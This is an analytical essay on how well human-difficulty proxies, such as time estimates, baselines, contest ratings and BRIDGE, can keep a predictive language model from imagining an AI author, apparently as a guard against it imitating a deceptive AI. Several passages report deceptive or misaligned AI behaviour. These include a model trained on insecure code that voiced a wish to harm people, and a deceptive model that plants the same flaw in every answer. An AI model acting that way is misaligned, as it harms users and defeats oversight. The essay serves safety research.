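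Ratings work well when some people solve a problem and others fail. When everyone fails, they give only a lower limit on its difficulty. Suppose 1,000 contestants rated 2,000 attempt a problem and all of them fail. At 95% confidence, the problem's rating is at least about 3,000, but the results fit a rating of 10,000 even better. Someone rated 3,000 would solve a 3,000-rated problem half the time and a 10,000-rated one practically never.

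Contest results also stop measuring human difficulty if entrants secretly use AI, because problems that AI can solve easily will then seem easy for people. A new subtask has no results, so somebody still has to judge which rated problems it resembles.

### Language models as judges

A user might ask a language model to rate the subtask instead. Li, Chen and colleagues (December 2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested this on 4,183 exam questions whose difficulty for students was known from field tests. They gave 21 models each question with its correct answer and asked how hard it would be for students. They then compared the models' difficulty rankings with those from the field tests, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

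They also had the 21 models answer the questions themselves and used the Rasch model to calculate how hard each question was for the group.

| Test | Questions | Average model's rating | Best model's rating | Difficulty from models' own results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
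| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The last three columns show correlations with the difficulty for students, all modest. Most models also rated the questions as easier than they were and within a narrow range.

Models that answered more questions correctly weren't reliably better at judging difficulty. GPT-5 answered about 95% of the questions correctly, but its ratings had an average correlation of 0.34, against 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues attribute this to a curse of knowledge. Among the third of the medical questions that students found hardest, more than 90% of the models answered 70% correctly. A model that answers nearly every question correctly can't use its own mistakes to judge what people find hard. Telling models to answer as a weak student hardly helped, since their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

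The explanation is incomplete, because the weakest models were the worst judges of difficulty, and GPT-5 was the best judge on the medical questions. Judging a subject's difficulty seems to require some knowledge of it, but beyond a certain point more knowledge doesn't improve judgement.

Averaging can improve the ratings. When GPT-5 rated each question four times, once normally and then as if for a weak, an average and a strong student, the average rating had a correlation of 0.47. Combining different models helped on SAT mathematics but not on the medical questions. The models agreed with one another more than with the students, and averaging can't remove errors they share.

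All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and none was trained on student results for this purpose. The test was also easier than judging research subtasks, because exam questions are short, have known answers and resemble many others in the training data.

### Human time inferred from AI results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, avoid asking anyone for a judgement. Their method estimates each task's difficulty from which AI models succeed at it, much as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's data, and then converts that difficulty into human hours. The conversion is a straight line fitted to tasks with known human times:

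log(human time) = slope × difficulty + constant

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. If a task is two units harder than one that takes people 30 minutes, its predicted time is about two and a half hours.

On METR's tasks, difficulty for AI accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, partly because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. A harder check used Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges with recorded times for the first people to solve them. BRIDGE's predictions accounted for 45% of the variation there, and 92% of the predictions were between half and double the recorded time.

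Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate human times from the task descriptions. On Cybench, both models got the order of the tasks roughly right but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, where experts sorted the tasks into time brackets, the models' estimates covered too narrow a range to separate the longer brackets. BRIDGE did better on both benchmarks. A user who relied on the models' estimates for work like Cybench would reject too many subtasks, which is less dangerous than accepting too many.

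BRIDGE could make the more dangerous error of rating a task as quick for people when they find it hard. It assigns the same human time to any two tasks that are equally difficult for AI, even if people find one much harder. Suppose AI makes 10% of the attempts at each task and succeeds in 90% of them. If people succeed in half of their attempts at the first task, the probability that a successful attempt came from AI is 17%. If they succeed in only 1% of their attempts at the second, it is 91%. The medical questions show that some tasks are easy for AI but hard for people, and BRIDGE would rate these as quick for people.

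BRIDGE also works poorly for the hardest tasks, as contest ratings do. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because difficulty estimates for those tasks would have been unreliable. BRIDGE therefore can't usefully estimate the difficulty of a subtask that no current model can solve.

### "Unsolved" as a rating

The most common difficulty rating for research problems is "unsolved". A problem may be unsolved because hardly anyone has tried it, so this rating doesn't establish that the human success rate is near zero.

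The best-studied examples come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" on the site meant in practice that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

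In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a research agent built on Google's Gemini on 700 of these open problems (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Mathematicians reached a verdict on 200 of its proposed solutions. They found 137 wrong and another 50 correct only for a flawed or misread version of the question. Nine of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled one problem, and another was a variant of a question from a 2012 olympiad selection test.

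Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They think the right expert could easily have solved any of them, with one possible exception. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody has confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

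Some problems are open only because they are new. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, and 36 of those records were for problems posed in 2026.

An obscure problem may be well within human reach and still be a bad one to give a predictive model, because AI is more likely to have written the solution. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who examined OpenAI's solution to a famous Erdős problem, points out that a person chooses a few questions to think about, while the best autonomous AI results have come from working through whole lists of problems. Suppose the right expert would solve an obscure problem half the time and AI only 5% of the time, but AI makes 50 attempts for every human attempt. The probability that AI wrote a given solution is then 83%.

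### What experts say about open problems

Epoch AI collects more detailed ratings for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. The mathematicians who contribute problems report how many people have seriously tried to solve each one, and guess how long the person best suited to it would need, working full time, for a 50% chance of success. In the first set of 14 problems, the guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. The mathematicians stressed that these guesses might be no better than noise.

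Epoch AI's other rating, notability, measures importance. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a problem belongs in the top category if the median mathematician would want to hear about its solution, even when the problem is outside their field. Erdős's cash prizes reflected both importance and difficulty. A user who treats either notability or prize money as a difficulty rating could reject an important problem that is easy to solve, or accept an unimportant one that is nearly impossible.

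Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives both difficulty ratings for a problem and models' results on it. Will Brian, who contributed the problem, reported 5 to 10 serious attempts and guessed that an expert would need one to three months. GPT-5.4 Pro then solved it. In later tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it in two of four runs.

Like a small baseline, five to ten failed attempts are weak evidence that people can't solve a problem. Even after ten failures, the true success rate could be as high as 26%. Brian had wondered whether the approach the AI took might work, but thought it looked hard to carry out.

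The solution also changed how experts rated the problem. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* said the result was publishable in a specialist journal, as Brian had judged in advance. A few months later, Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. Ratings made before anyone knew the answer are therefore preferable.

### Problems that resisted sustained effort

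There was much stronger evidence that the unit distance problem was hard. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, and later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked and simplified the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). Alon believes that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem.

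When a problem has never been solved, the record of failure can still give a rough estimate of the chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession says that if an event hasn't happened in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). If each year counts as a trial, a problem that has gone 80 years without a solution has a 1 in 82 chance, or about 1.2%, of being solved in the next year. The rule treats every year alike, so it ignores changes in how many people work on the problem and what methods they have.

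But Bloom points out that most of those people mainly tried to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it. To disprove it, a good mathematician had to spend serious time looking for a counterexample, expect a generalisation of Erdős's original construction to work, and know the relevant number theory. Few people, if any, met all those conditions. Jacob Tsimerman briefly looked for a counterexample but made no progress. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group with the expertise of the nine co-authors would have found one if somebody had assembled it to look for one.

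If Wood is right, the disproof was always human-achievable but not human-likely, because nobody had a reason to assemble the group. Eighty years of failure were therefore good evidence of what people would do by default, but not of what they could do.

W. T. Gowers, another co-author, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down, an expert without them would have to search through up to 2^*k* possibilities, so each extra bit doubles the maximum search. The first hint for the unit distance problem, to look for a counterexample, is nominally one bit but is worth more because almost everyone expected the conjecture to be true. Gowers suspects that an expert would need fairly few hints in total.

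A user who splits a problem into subtasks supplies hints of this kind. "Look for a counterexample built from this family of number fields" is far easier for people than the original problem. But someone has to find the hints first, and Litt has written that, in his own work, discovering the right lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

### Why a new proof now suggests an AI author

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI on open problems that experts consider hard. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open Erdős problems for their difficulty and interest, requiring that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

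In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra raised its total of solved conjectures to five. It solved one of the first two it had solved in all six attempts and the other in all four. Of the conjectures it never solved, it attempted 56 between two and five times each. Bloom had judged all 68 to be hard for people, and that judgement didn't distinguish the ones a model would solve every time.

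If people had a 1.2% chance of solving each conjecture in a given year, they would solve fewer than one of the 68 a year on average. One model solved two in a single run. At those rates, AI would produce about 70% of the solutions in a year with only one such run, and by late 2026 AI companies were attempting far more problems than a single run covers.

Published results support the same conclusion. Gowers called the unit distance result the first case, at least in his field, of AI solving a famous open problem without human help. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Shurui Liu, 2026) next lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, found with Claude Fable 5, and ten results from OpenAI in August. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with no human authors, produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the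 Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and released in the proof-checking language Lean.

If a predictor's training data includes this record, two patterns favor attributing the next proof of a famous problem to an AI. People have rarely solved such problems, and most of the recent solutions in the data involved AI. Data ending in early 2026 would contain only the first pattern and a few minor AI results. Putting an earlier date in the prompt doesn't help much, because the data also shows that the problem was still open then.

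Many of these announcements report only successes, as Adamczewski and Bloom complain, so they are little help in estimating how often AI fails. That matters less for author inference, since failed attempts are mostly missing from a predictor's data too.

Human names on a paper don't establish that humans did the reasoning either. A member of the team that solved a long-standing problem about the Mathieu group M23 said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI first recorded that solution as human, and in September 2026 it introduced a "human + AI" label for work in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous. For a new proof of this kind, the model may predict a paper with a human byline, a human-written introduction and an argument produced by an AI.

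### Human difficulty and model difficulty

A rating measures human difficulty only if it would change when people got better or worse at the task while AI stayed the same.

| Rating | Would it change if people got worse at the task? |
| --- | --- |
| Judges' predicted success rate | Only if the judges noticed |
| Rating from exam or contest results | Yes, unless many entrants use AI |
| A language model's own rating | Only if its training data or the prompt reflected the change |
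| Difficulty calculated from AI results | No |
| BRIDGE's human completion time | No, unless someone refitted the conversion to new human times |
| "Unsolved" | Partly, but AI can now end it too |

BRIDGE's times are in human hours, but they depend only on how AIs did on the subtask, so they are as easy to misread as time horizons. They belong in the AI half of the odds formula, where a short time makes an AI author more likely unless separate evidence shows that people also do the subtask well.

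## How well the estimates flag requests attributed to AI authors

A user who accepts or rejects subtasks by their difficulty can make two kinds of error. A miss is a request that the user accepts as within human reach but the predictor attributes to a non-human author. A false alarm is a request that the user rejects as too hard but the predictor would have attributed to a human. Counting either error requires a record of who the predictor inferred wrote each request. No published study appears to have compared measured human difficulty with a model's judgement of who wrote the text, so nobody knows the error rates of the four proxies.

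There is evidence, though, on the safeguard's two assumptions, which are that models infer whether a person or an AI wrote a text and that better work makes them favour an AI as the author.

### Whether models infer who wrote a text

In 2023 there was little direct evidence beyond a GPT-3.5 essay credited to "an AI writer". Hubinger and colleagues got that completion by putting the words "This article was written by" at the end of the essay. When they put the same words at the start, the model's completion was "Sophia". They suggest that the finished essay may have looked AI-written, or that those words rarely come at the end of an article unless the author is an AI.

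The researchers caution that the same prompt gave different results when they tried it again later, although they had set the model to choose the most likely word every time. They also note that OpenAI had trained this version to follow instructions, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI. The essay was quite ordinary, so the sample gives no reason to think that quality affected the answer.

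Recent models are much better at this. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one document at a time and asked who had written its prose and who had come up with its ideas. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the texts produced entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. On a smaller sample, accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Accuracy on ideas for the same three models rose from 54% to 80% and then 97%.

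This progress may explain some of the weaker results from older models. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of them had written a given text, and their answers were close to random. Identifying which model wrote a text is also harder than telling whether its author was human.

The judgement about ideas matters for subtasks such as proofs, because a person may write up an argument that an AI found. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. Some models may therefore classify a whole work as human because a person wrote the prose.

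The models' reasons were mostly about style. Hedged claims counted as a sign of AI prose, explicit morals as a sign of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. Good work often contains such detail, so a better text can look more human.

All the models in that study answered a direct question, whereas a predictor infers the author implicitly while continuing a text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six pre-trained models, which are closer to pure predictors, and their post-trained versions. All these models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, making them much smaller than the leading models. Laubrock gave them German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, some written by people and some by AI, and compared the probabilities they assigned to the answers "human" and "AI".

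Given a random pair of one human text and one AI text, a model that guesses will give the AI text the higher AI score half the time. The median result for the pre-trained models was 49%. But simple classifiers that Laubrock trained on the models' internal activity typically ranked about 83% of such pairs correctly for chat messages, 97% for newspaper articles and over 99% for textbook summaries. The models' internal activity therefore contained information that separated human texts from AI texts, but their answers hardly reflected it.

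This doesn't show whether the models would use it when continuing a text. A model might continue in an AI's style without being able to identify the author as an AI. Classifiers that only counted words did about as well as classifiers that used the models' internal activity, so that activity may reflect vocabulary rather than any concept of an author.

Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of an AI author by 16. In the pre-trained models, it multiplied them by between 1.2 and 4. In five of the six post-trained versions, it multiplied them by at least 39, and in one by more than 50,000. So even with accurate figures, a user who applies the odds formula could get a result far above or below the predictor's own estimate.

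### Whether better work changes the inferred author

Chess is convenient to study because ratings measure the quality of play and the website Lichess labels accounts that belong to chess programs. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, needed data from human players only and checked how much of the public record came from accounts labelled as bots or flagged by Lichess for breaking its rules. Their share was close to zero at club level, 12–42% at ratings of 2800–2900, 59–77% at 2900–3000, and 76–98% above 3000.

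Some of the flagged accounts may not have used a chess program, but the pattern fits what Hubinger and colleagues would predict. Carlson found 105 verified human players above 3000, so people can play at that level, though a player at that level is unlikely to be human. A predictor that had learned these shares should therefore attribute such a game to a machine unless other evidence in the prompt suggested a person. However, the shares describe the data, and Carlson did not use them to test what any model predicts about a player.

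Several chess models take a rating as input and predict the move a person with that rating would make. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied one of these, Maia-2, on positions they picked because a higher rating turns a blunder into the best move. Maia-2 chose the best move 14% of the time when they set the rating below 1200 and 89% of the time at 1800–1999. The difference is partly due to how they selected the positions.

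Jiao and colleagues then found that the model's internal activity encoded the relevant chess information even when the model was predicting a beginner's moves. Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from this activity with about 96% accuracy at every rating. Retraining only the final layer, which turns the activity into a move, raised the best-move rate at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%.

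This supports the view that a predictor matches its work to the author it is given, and does weaker work when given a weaker author. It isn't evidence about switching from a human author to an AI, because the input states the player's rating and the model is always asked to predict a human.

Requests beyond human ability are possible with a newer version, Maia-3. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, explains that it represents a rating as a mixture of two learned patterns, one for weak play and one for strong:

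weight on the strong pattern = rating ÷ 5,000

A rating of 2,500 is an equal mixture, and a rating of 4,000, well beyond any human, is 80% strong. No point on the scale separates human players from programs. Litman tested only ratings from 700 to 2,500, so the results don't show what Maia-3 does with a superhuman request.

Carlson tested Maia-3 near the top of the human range, using only games by verified people. Adding analysis from a chess engine reduced Maia-3's prediction error by about 0.5% at ratings of 2500–2600 but by 22% above 3000. Carlson concludes that the rating input "loses its grounding" at that level, and thinks Maia-3 lacks the calculation that elite players do. Another possibility is that Maia-3 predicts machine-like moves at such ratings. Comparing its predictions with the moves of elite players and bots could help distinguish these explanations.

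Other experiments condition a model on a reward instead of a rating. *Decision Transformer* (2021) trained models on records of past behaviour, each marked with the total reward still to come. A user asks for a reward, and the model predicts the actions that would go with it. On every task, the rewards it obtained rose with the rewards requested. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, it could do better when asked for a higher score than any in its training data.

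That success may not extend to other tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't constrain what a model does when the requested reward is far above anything in the data. Asking a text predictor for work of unprecedented quality is similar. The model might produce better work, ordinary work presented as better, or something else.

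These experiments also suggest a way to explain exceptional results without AI. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes earlier findings that a model asked for a very high reward may "count on luck". Suppose half the players in the data are cautious and always score 10, while the other half gamble, scoring 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Both groups average 10, but only gamblers score 100, so a model asked for a score of 100 should predict a gambler.

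In this example, the requested quality changes the inferred source from one kind of person to another. Similarly, a request for a remarkable discovery might lead a predictor to infer a lucky researcher, or one who exaggerates. Rejecting such a request would be a false alarm, though the resulting work might not be worth having.

A model may also produce better work than people usually do, even when the user hasn't asked for it. *Transcendence* (2024) trained chess models on human games up to a maximum rating, without giving them the ratings, and argues that such models can outplay everyone in their data at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely moves more often. Different players make different mistakes, so the most popular move can be better than what any one of them would typically play. The improvement comes from agreement among human players and involves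 no AI author.

### Assistants that already write as an AI

Most people now use AI through assistants, to which the concern may not apply. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning, as teaching a model to play one AI character. If a model has learned to do this, it will write as that character even when the request is one a human could easily fulfil.

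*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) supports this objection. It argues that a pre-trained model can take on whatever personality fits the context, and that post-training removes this flexibility because developers want the model's replies and voice to be consistent.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) suggests that the change affects more than tone. The researchers measured how uncertain models were about the next word while reading answers by five models to the same questions. The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B was much more certain when reading its own answers than the other models' answers, while the pre-trained version showed almost no difference. When the researchers told the models to act as pirates, each was still most certain about its own pirate text.

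Asvin G. and Lindsey also tracked the change through the training of another model, OLMo 3. After training on example conversations, the model was more certain about its own text only when that text appeared as the Assistant's reply. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, strengthened the effect and extended it to other text. They interpret this as a shift from simulating characters towards acting as one.

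All the compared texts came from AI models, however, so the comparison doesn't test whether AI writing can be told from human writing. Part of the effect may also arise simply because a model's predictions become more certain after words it rated as likely, and its own words are usually ones it rated as likely.

The main reply to the objection is that post-training may itself be a form of conditioning. Hubinger and colleagues apply this to reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the pre-trained model's predictions. In theory, the best result of such training is

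new probability of a text ∝ pre-trained probability × exp(reward ÷ penalty strength)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward acting as evidence. If the penalty strength is 1 and one text earns three more points than another, its probability relative to the other increases about 20-fold. The comparison to Bayes' rule is less useful when the penalty is weak, because the reward then outweighs nearly everything the model learned in pre-training.

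If the reply is right, the concern also applies to training. Rewarding a model for work that people seldom produce would be much like asking for that work in a prompt, and could favour an AI author for the same reason. Users wouldn't undo that effect by later choosing easy subtasks.

A fair amount of evidence supports the reply. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also made it express a wish to harm people. This largely stopped when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, because the same code was then no longer evidence of a malicious author. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. The model then replied in German when told to be Pangolin, though it had never seen an example of such a reply.

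The characters can also be human. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on third-person stories about people, and the Assistant took on some of the characters' traits. Marks and colleagues also report that the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to the Assistant exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters.

Both positions can be partly right, since post-training may select a character the model already knows and then make the model unusually attached to it. The practical result for a user is much the same. If an assistant treats all its replies as written by an AI, every request the user clears is a miss by definition, false alarms can't happen, and the four proxies measure the wrong thing.

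The kind of AI the model imagines could still matter. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which adding descriptions of malign AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse. A very demanding request might suggest a more dangerous AI than an easy one, but none of these experiments varied the difficulty of the request.

### Comparing the four proxies

For a pre-trained model, each proxy's known weaknesses suggest where it would err. The table assumes that the predictor follows the odds formula and that a user who relies on a time horizon rejects the subtasks that AI can probably do.

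| Proxy | What it measures | Typical error | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completion-time estimate | Hours needed by a person who succeeds | The expert imagines the wrong worker or ignores people who would fail | Short proofs that need a rare idea | Long but routine work, such as labelling recordings |
| Baseline success rate | Share of human attempts that meet the standard | Too few attempts, or participants unlike the supposed author | Tasks that people often manage but AI does in far greater numbers | Specialist work tested on non-specialists or with too little time |
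| 50% time horizon | Length of task that an AI completes half the time | A horizon for software applied to other work | Tasks beyond the horizon at which AI still does better than people | Everyday tasks that both people and AI do well |
| Difficulty rating | Hardness according to judges, past results or a model | Judges underrate hard tasks, and some ratings reflect only what AI finds hard | Tasks that are hard for people but easy for AI | Easy problems with a large prize or a high rating for importance |

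A baseline success rate should cause the fewest misses, because it directly measures one of the quantities that determine which author a request is attributed to. It also takes the most resources to obtain, and small baselines can cause many false alarms.

A stricter limit reduces misses more with some proxies than with others. Requiring people to succeed in 50% of attempts instead of 10% rules out many tasks at which AI has a large advantage, but cutting a time limit from eight hours to two doesn't rule out short proofs that need a rare idea.

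All the proxies that measure difficulty for people also miss requests that are easy but call for a kind of text that AI mostly writes. Only an estimate of AI's share of that text can flag these requests.

The number of false alarms depends on how much weight the predictor gives to quality. In an earlier example, AI wrote 1% of the works and was 500 times as likely as people to reach the standard, which made an AI author 83% likely. If the predictor gives quality only half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, the factor of 500 shrinks to its square root, about 22, and the probability of an AI author falls to 18%. A user who then rejected the request because people rarely do such work would raise a false alarm, despite having judged its difficulty correctly.

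Laubrock's pre-trained models gave a stated AI share between 6% and 51% of its proper weight. Nobody has measured the weight that models give to quality. If it is similarly low, a hundredfold drop in the human success rate would multiply the odds of an AI author by between 1.3 and 10, instead of by 100. Difficulty limits would then reject much of the work that the predictor would have attributed to people.

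### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test needs tasks whose human success rates are already known. Large mathematics contests are a good source, since thousands of people attempt the same problems. Researchers could choose problems from one field that 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% of entrants solved. At the lowest rate, a contest would need 20,000 entrants to produce about ten successes. The contests should be more recent than the model's training data, so that it can't have memorized the results.

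Within each group, the researchers would choose some problems that AI usually solves and others that it usually fails. Without this step, they couldn't tell whether the model was responding to how rarely people succeed or to how often AI does.

Style is the main thing to hold fixed, because models can easily recognise AI prose. The simplest way is to leave out the solution. Each prompt could be a contest record, in the same format and with the same date, that states the problem and says the entrant solved it. The entrant's type would come next, and researchers would measure the probabilities that a pre-trained model assigns to "human" and "AI" at that point. Leaving out the solution also matches how the safeguard works, since the user has to decide before any solution exists.

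Testers should try both orders of the two options, because one of Laubrock's pre-trained models called 89% of the chat messages AI with one order and none with the other. A third option, such as "fictional", would also be useful, because Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model may mistake a very unlikely document for fiction or for a prompt someone invented to test it.

The odds formula predicts a straight line:

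log(odds of AI author) = constant + *b* × log(AI success rate ÷ human success rate)

The constant depends on AI's share of the attempts, and *b* is the weight the model gives quality. Human success falls by a factor of 1,000 from the easiest group to the hardest. If AI success stays the same across groups, the odds of an AI author should rise 1,000-fold when *b* is 1 and about 32-fold when it is 0.5. If *b* is zero, quality doesn't affect the model's estimate, and choosing easier subtasks won't make a human author more likely. Fitting separate weights for the human and AI success rates would show whether the model uses only one of them.

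Laubrock's results show that the probabilities a model states may not reflect what it does when it writes. The researchers should therefore also have the model continue each record with a solution, and check whether an AI-text detector flags more of the solutions to the rarer problems. Subject matter could affect the detector, so they would also need to run it on human solutions to the same problems and compare the results.

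The researchers would use the same records to measure each proxy's error rates. Experts would estimate how long the problems take, small groups would attempt them, and judges and models would rate the problems. For each proxy, the researchers would set a cutoff using half of the problems, then count the misses and false alarms on the other half. They would also have to decide in advance what probability of an AI author is too high, because a proxy that works well at 50% may work badly at 5%.

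A smaller first version could use chess. Researchers would train a small predictor on unfiltered Lichess games, each followed by the account type, then have it predict the type for new games. Carlson's shares show roughly what it should learn at each rating. Half of the test records would include the players' ratings, and the other half would include only the moves. If the probability of a bot rises with the rating only when the rating is visible, the model has learned which types of account hold high ratings but doesn't infer the type of player from the quality of the moves.

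## Applying the estimates to a whole set of subtasks

A hard problem may split into hundreds of subtasks, and the small risks in each add up. If each of 200 requests has an independent 1% chance of an AI author, the chance of at least one AI author is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though every request passed a fairly strict test.

### Independent and correlated risks

Hubinger and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the most serious case, in which the imagined author is a deceptive AI. If the probability of such an author is *p* for each request, a user can make about 1 ÷ *p* requests before expecting to meet one. At 1%, that is 100 requests. To keep the total risk across 200 requests at 5%, the risk per request would have to be about 1 in 3,900.

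The total risk is much lower if the AI authors are mostly ordinary chatbots. If one in a thousand of them has a hidden aim, the chance that at least one of the 200 requests has a misaligned author is only about 0.2%. Near the floor, where almost any AI author would be misaligned, the full 87% applies.

These figures assume independent risks, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that the risks may be correlated. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that deceptive AIs are common, but the predictor has enough information to determine whether they are. Then either all 200 answers imitate a deceptive AI or none do, and the chance of getting any such answer stays at 1% however many requests the user makes. If the predictor lacks that information and assigns a 1% chance on each request, each answer carries a separate risk, and the total risk grows with the number of requests.

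The average number of bad answers is two in both cases, but when the risks are fully correlated, that average comes from a 1% chance that all 200 answers are bad. In an intermediate case, the requests fall into ten groups of 20, and all the requests in a group turn out the same way. The chance of at least one bad group is then about 10%.

Correlation also determines whether it helps to ask several times and take a majority vote, which Hubinger and colleagues mention as a possible safeguard. With three independent runs per subtask and a 1% risk on each run, the chance that at least two of the answers have AI authors is about 0.03% per subtask, or 6% over all 200 subtasks. But across the 600 requests, the chance that at least one answer has an AI author is 99.8%, so voting helps only if a single bad answer does no harm by itself. If the risks are fully correlated, voting doesn't help at all.

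Against ordinary mistakes, voting can work extremely well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. They requested each move separately and sampled answers until one was three votes ahead. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the winner is right after a lead of *k* votes is

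1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*)

With *p* at 99% and a lead of three, the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to about one in a million. The model got every move right, but a few moves had unusually high error rates, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues also had to discard overlong and badly formatted answers, because these tended to contain errors that the model repeated. A deceptive model would be a worse problem, since it might put the same deliberate flaw in every answer.

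### Feeding answers back in

Hubinger and colleagues warn against trying to get more out of a predictor by putting its first answer into the next prompt and asking it to continue. A prompt that contains a year's research with today's date describes all of that research appearing overnight, which is very unlikely even if the same research would be quite likely to appear over a year.

Suppose people have a 1 in 10 chance of producing each of five results in a given week, and the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an AI that could fake any of them. For one result, the odds that the AI rather than people produced it are 1 to 1,000. If the results are independent, people have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing all five in the same week, so the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the AI. A single productive team might make the combination more likely than independence implies, but each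 added result still makes a human explanation less likely.

One limit, Hubinger and colleagues note, is that the predictor may eventually predict, correctly, that a predictive model like itself wrote the earlier answers. They still consider this dangerous, because it may not predict that such a model is aligned. The prediction also becomes circular, since whatever a model writes next is an accurate prediction of what it would write.

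Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models' extra certainty about their own writing was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, so the problem of models recognising their own text may grow with scale. In *Know Thyself?*, models were poor at identifying their own text but often credited high-quality text to the GPT and Claude families. This suggests that good work fed back into a prompt could make a model infer an AI author even when it doesn't recognise the work as its own. The models were asked which AI model wrote the text, so the result doesn't show whether they would have credited good text to an AI rather than a human.

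Earlier answers can also make later ones worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) assigned a number to each word in a list and had models keep a running total as the words came up. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first word, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier answers, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it.

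Sinha and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on prediction, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. If so, a predictor matches the quality of the preceding text, much as it would match an author.

In mathematics, users can often avoid feeding the model's answers back to it by making the next request conditional. They can ask for a proof that lemma B follows if lemma A is true, instead of including the model's proof of A in the prompt. Mathematicians publish such results before anyone has proved A, so the prompt describes nothing unusual. But the work on B may be wasted if A turns out to be false.

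### Difficulty in the split and in the joining

A problem can be hard even when each of its pieces is easy. To find the factors of 8,051, for example, it helps to notice that the number is 90² − 7². The rest is school arithmetic, because 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97. A judge would rightly rate both "calculate 90 − 7" and "calculate 90 + 7" as easy. For a number with hundreds of digits, the subtraction and addition would still be easy, but finding the right squares could be hopeless.

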